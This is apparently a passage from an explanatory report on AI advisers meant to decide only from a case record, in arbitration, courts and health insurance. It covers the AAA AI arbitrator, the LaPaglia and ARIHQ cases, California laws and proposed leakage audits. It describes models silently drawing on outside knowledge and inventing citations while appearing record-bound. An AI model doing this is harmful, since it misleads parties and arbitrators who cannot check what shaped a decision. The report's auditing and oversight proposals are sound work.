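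No technique performed best overall. On the two more realistic sets of questions, the techniques brought almost no average improvement over doing nothing, because those that made models follow conflicting passages more closely also made them follow irrelevant ones. For instance, switching off the recall components improved results on conflicting passages but worsened them on irrelevant ones. However, three of the techniques brought every model to a perfect score on simple invented conflicts. Much of the evidence for steering comes from such conflicts, so it probably overstates how well steering would work on an arbitrator's real case file.

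Model size often mattered as much as the technique. Larger models generally did better on the realistic questions, although on one set a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters matched an unmodified one with 32 billion.

The overall scores are a poor guide for choosing an adviser because, when a passage is irrelevant, Hagström and colleagues give a model credit for the answer it would have given without the passage. That makes sense for a general assistant whose search has failed, but it rewards a record-bound adviser for using outside knowledge, which the law forbids. A tribunal should look at the results for relevant and conflicting passages, and run its own test of irrelevant ones in which only abstention earns credit. That test should use whole case files, since no passage in the benchmark is longer than a paragraph. It should also include questions that require background knowledge,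 to catch a technique that keeps the model to the record by leaving it unable to understand what the record says.

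## Record-bound AI in arbitration, courts and health insurance

Researchers can run a model hundreds of times on altered files, but the parties to a real case usually see one decision and must infer from it what influenced the result. Arbitrators and judges already use AI under these conditions. The closest real counterpart to the rain dispute is the "AI arbitrator" of the American Arbitration Association, a large nonprofit that administers private disputes. According to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system opened that November for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone.

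### How the AI arbitrator works

Despite the name, a human arbitrator decides every case, and both parties must agree to use the system. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The parties upload their position statements, exhibits and legal authorities. The system describes each document, and the parties correct the descriptions.
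2. The system summarizes the whole case, and both parties comment on the summary.
3. The human arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then settles which issues the system should analyse.
4. The system analyses those issues and drafts an award with citations to the record.
5. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the award.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the analysis or the draft award. If the system recalled that March had been unusually wet and wrote this in its summary, either party could object that nobody had submitted any weather data. But only the arbitrator would have a chance to notice if that memory made the analysis more generous to the contractor. The citations would not help much, because a model can cite the right page of the record for a finding it got elsewhere.

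The arbitrator's own reading of the file is therefore the main safeguard. In May 2026 the system accepted claims of up to $25,000, and the file for a claim that small may be short enough to read in full. Travers Smith, a law firm, suggests that parties would want to know whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. These results would be worth publishing, though if arbitrators rarely changed the drafts, that could mean either that the drafts were good or that arbitrators tended to defer to them.

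Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association has since opened it to commercial disputes as well, but its page on the service gives no count of awards. The association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 mention a fault that sends parties duplicate emails after a final award, so some cases have probably reached that stage, if only in testing.

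The association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, and now calls these figures "early results". It published the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, from "early testing", so they probably don't come from decided cases.

The release notes also show that ordinary software bugs can make a decision depart from the record. The association had fixed one bug that sometimes kept the system from retrieving supporting documents, and another that let it use an analysis of the issues before that analysis was complete. A remaining bug could make a case page wrongly report that the claimant had filed no position statement. When a document doesn't reach the model, the text it reads is incomplete, and most models answer anyway.

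### Training on past awards

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. This training raises three questions about a draft that is supposed to be based on the record.

The launch announcement does not specify whether the training included the case files as well as the awards. An award contains an arbitrator's findings but not the diaries and letters behind them. A model trained on awards without the files would learn what findings usually look like rather than how to derive them from evidence.

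Past awards also contain facts about particular companies. Suppose one of the 1,500 awards included a finding that the contractor in the rain dispute had inflated an earlier delay claim. That finding would be extra-record information, and worse than a press report in one respect, because awards are usually private and the contractor might not suspect that the model had been trained on this one. The association states that its training protects confidentiality, possibly by removing the names, but it doesn't explain how.

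The association could check for this problem more easily than most users of AI because it knows which awards it used for training. The system already produces a checklist of the parties so that the human arbitrator can look for conflicts of interest, and staff could search the training awards for the same names before accepting a case. They would still know little about what the underlying language model had learned before the association trained it further.

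The hardest question is how averages from past cases should affect an award. Quinn Emanuel describes the system as applying "historical decision-making" to new facts. If arbitrators have generally awarded 60% of the rain days that contractors claim, a model could move from the five days recorded in the diary toward 60% of the twelve claimed, or about seven. A human arbitrator with long experience might do the same, but the two extra days would come from an average of other sites instead of the diary, which is the kind of substitution the majority objected to in *Ross*.

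Neither the launch announcement nor the October 2025 answers report a test of leakage. The association could run one by submitting the same file twice, once under the name of a contractor in the training awards and once under an invented name. If the two drafts differed more than drafts from repeated runs of an identical file, the name would have affected the draft.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

A human arbitrator who uses a chatbot privately leaves even less to examine. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. The petition, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, alleged that the arbitrator had relied on AI and that the award contained facts nobody had put in the record:

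- The game platform Roblox had done well with "more mature content like horror elements".
- Sony and Microsoft had become partners in cloud gaming the year before.
- Chinese developers and platforms were major competitors.

There was little evidence that AI was responsible. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT about one paragraph of the 27-page award and received the response that the paragraph's awkward and repetitive style suggested AI. Valve answered that this was the only purported evidence, and pointed out that a quotation in the petition itself does not appear in the 1853 case cited as its source.

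The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding who was right, because the dispute did not involve more than $75,000, which a federal court requires to hear this kind of case. No court has found that the arbitrator used AI or that the three statements came from outside the record.

The petition mostly challenged how the arbitrator wrote the award, which is very hard to prove. It is much easier to check whether the statements had a source in the record, by searching the transcript and exhibits. If they had none, the arbitrator used extra-record information, whether it came from ChatGPT, a magazine or his own interest in games. It also wouldn't matter whether Roblox has horror games, which the petition denied. A court would still have to decide whether the statements affected the result. The petition called the Roblox remark only tangentially related to the dispute, but the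 statements about competition could have mattered more, because the arbitrator had to assess Valve's market power.

Even a court with jurisdiction might have done little. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Law professor David Horton, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), says courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. He doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award.

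### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

In April 2026, a Canadian court annulled an arbitral award over the arbitrator's use of AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. A clinic had claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a Quebec health authority for services between 2019 and 2022. The authority argued that the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline for bringing disputes. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator agreed and dismissed the claim.

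The award's only legal authorities were three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award that did not exist, and a scholarly article that nobody could find. The Quebec Superior Court held that an error of law is not a ground for annulment, so it rejected the argument that the award was contrary to public policy. But it found, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had improperly delegated his decision to AI, so it annulled the award and told the parties to appoint another arbitrator.

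The arbitrator gave a different account to the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review*. He said he wrote the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the tool added invented cases to a conclusion he had already reached, much as models sometimes add citations to answers they already have. Only the court's finding has legal force, but it relied on circumstantial evidence, and either account would explain the fictitious citations.

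The court compared AI tools to law clerks and research assistants, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. It accepted that an award could survive "minimal or peripheral" use of AI. This award failed because the only authorities supporting its reasoning were invented.

### Invented law and outside facts

*ARIHQ* shows what courts may do about fictitious law, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do about facts from outside the record, because the two faults differ in almost every practical respect.

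An arbitrator may generally research the law, so using a real case that neither side cited is not necessarily a problem. The authorities in *ARIHQ* were a problem because they did not exist. Disputed facts, however, must come from the record. An arbitrator breaks this rule by using an accurate rainfall figure from outside the record, but not by relying on a false statement in the site diary, because the other side had the chance to challenge it.

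Outside facts are also harder to detect than fake citations. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in minutes, but finding an outside fact requires comparing the award with the whole file, and even that works only if the award states the fact. A research tool that cites only real cases would have prevented the fault in *ARIHQ*, but it would not keep a remembered rainfall figure out of an award.

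The legal remedies for relying on a fact outside the record depend on the country. Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award if the tribunal relied on decisive AI-generated evidence that the parties never had a chance to debate, which is close to the rule in *Ohio Bell*. In England, the losing party would also have to show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity, which is difficult when nobody knows how much the fact mattered. These are a law firm's predictions, and no court decision has yet confirmed them.

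### California's new rule for arbitrators

California's Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) also bars an arbitrator from relying on "information generated by generative artificial intelligence outside the record" without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Most California laws take effect on the following January 1, so arbitrators will probably have to comply from 2027.

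The second rule resembles official notice in agencies. It would work well if the adviser in the rain dispute reported that the city had 140 millimetres of rain that month, because the arbitrator could pass the figure on to the parties and ask for comments. But like official notice, it fails if the adviser uses the figure without saying so, because the arbitrator then does not know there is anything to disclose.

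Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would have barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a procedural or substantive decision. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations* (2026) concluded that the bill, as it then stood, would have kept the American Arbitration Association's system out of California-based arbitrations. Another version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI for a ruling. The final law instead directs the state's Judicial Council to revisit its standard on AI.

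Under the final text, it is unclear whether an arbitrator who edits an AI-drafted award has delegated "any part" of the decision. This has little immediate effect on the association's system, which did not offer binding arbitration in California as of July 2026.

### What judges use AI for

Judges' use of AI is somewhat better documented than arbitrators', thanks to a Northwestern University survey from December 2025. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Just over 22% used such tools weekly or daily, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?*.

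| Task | Judges who used AI for it | Judges who reported that others in chambers did |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% | 39.8% |
| Document review | 15.5% | 16.7% |

The second row matters more for keeping to the record, because a model that reviews exhibits for a judge may add facts from outside the record. By contrast, judges are free to look outside the file for cases on a legal question. The survey measured how many judges use AI, not how often the output contained an outside fact. Judges interested in AI may also have been more willing to respond.

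Most published error rates also concern the law. Lebovits cites a 2024 study in which general public chatbots without a legal database gave false answers to at least 58% of legal questions overall and at least 63% of questions about a case's central holding. The same year, Stanford researchers tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search real cases before answering. These tools still gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time.

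Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the rates are probably out of date. Even if current, they would be a poor guide to leakage because they measure only whether a tool stated the law correctly.

### Patient records and insurers

Health insurers also decide from a file. When a doctor requests a treatment, the insurer reviews the patient's records to determine whether the treatment is medically necessary, and software increasingly helps. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, specifies what such software must look at. An insurer has to ensure that an AI tool bases its determination, as applicable, on:

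- the patient's medical or other clinical history;
- the patient's individual circumstances, as the provider requesting the treatment presents them;
- other relevant clinical information in the patient's record.

The tool may not base its determination solely on a group dataset, meaning data about other patients. It also may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. By law, only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. State regulators can inspect the tools in audits.

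This is close to a legal version of the first condition for a record-bound adviser, that the answer must change when the record changes in a way that matters. A tool that recommended refusing every hospital stay longer than average, whatever the patient's chart contained, would violate that condition.

The law does much less to secure the second condition, that outside knowledge of the case must not affect the answer. It is more naturally read as allowing data about other patients to contribute, because it forbids relying *solely* on a group dataset. That ban would be unnecessary if the tool could use only the listed patient information. Allowing such data also makes medical sense, since nobody can judge whether a patient needs an operation without knowing how it has worked for others.

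The same reading could also allow information that clinicians would not want in the decision. Suppose a model has learned that a clinic often bills for unnecessary scans, and therefore gives less weight to its request for a patient who needs one. An insurer could argue that the model complied because it read the patient's chart and did not rely solely on a group dataset. As with the contractor's reputation in the rain dispute, the clinic's reputation would affect the decision without the patient or the doctor knowing to answer it. A regulator could test for this by running the same chart through the tool under several clinics' names.

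### How often does it happen?

The public cases provide almost no information about how often AI advisers use facts from outside the record. Axios reported in July 2026 that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified more than 1,700 cases in which generative AI hallucinated. Invented citations are easy to count because a reader can look them up, but usually nothing alerts a reader to an outside fact.

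The number of known leaks is roughly

known leaks = n × p × d

where n is the number of decisions made with AI, p is the share affected by outside facts and d is the chance that such a leak becomes public. Suppose that arbitrators used AI in 1,000 awards and two leaks became known. Perhaps 20% of the awards were affected and 1% of those leaks came to light. Or perhaps only 0.4% were affected and half came to light. Both give two known leaks, so the count can't distinguish a common problem from a rare one.

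In arbitration, even the number of cases is unknown because the proceedings are confidential, as Bloomberg Government notes. Following the Quebec ruling, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented case.

The leaks that become public are also likely to be unusual. The alleged remark about horror games in *LaPaglia* stood out because it seemed false and had little to do with the dispute. A true and relevant outside fact is more likely to change a decision, but readers are also more likely to assume it came from the file. The public cases therefore make outside facts look mainly like strange errors.

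An arbitration institution could get a better estimate by auditing finished awards. If its staff checked 300 randomly chosen AI-assisted awards against their files and found no unsourced facts, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such awards contain any. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of awards checked. This audit would cover only facts stated in the awards, so to estimate silent influence, the staff would have to rerun a sample of the cases with altered files or different party names and see which drafts changed. The American Arbitration Association has both the files and the system to do this without waiting for a losing party to complain.
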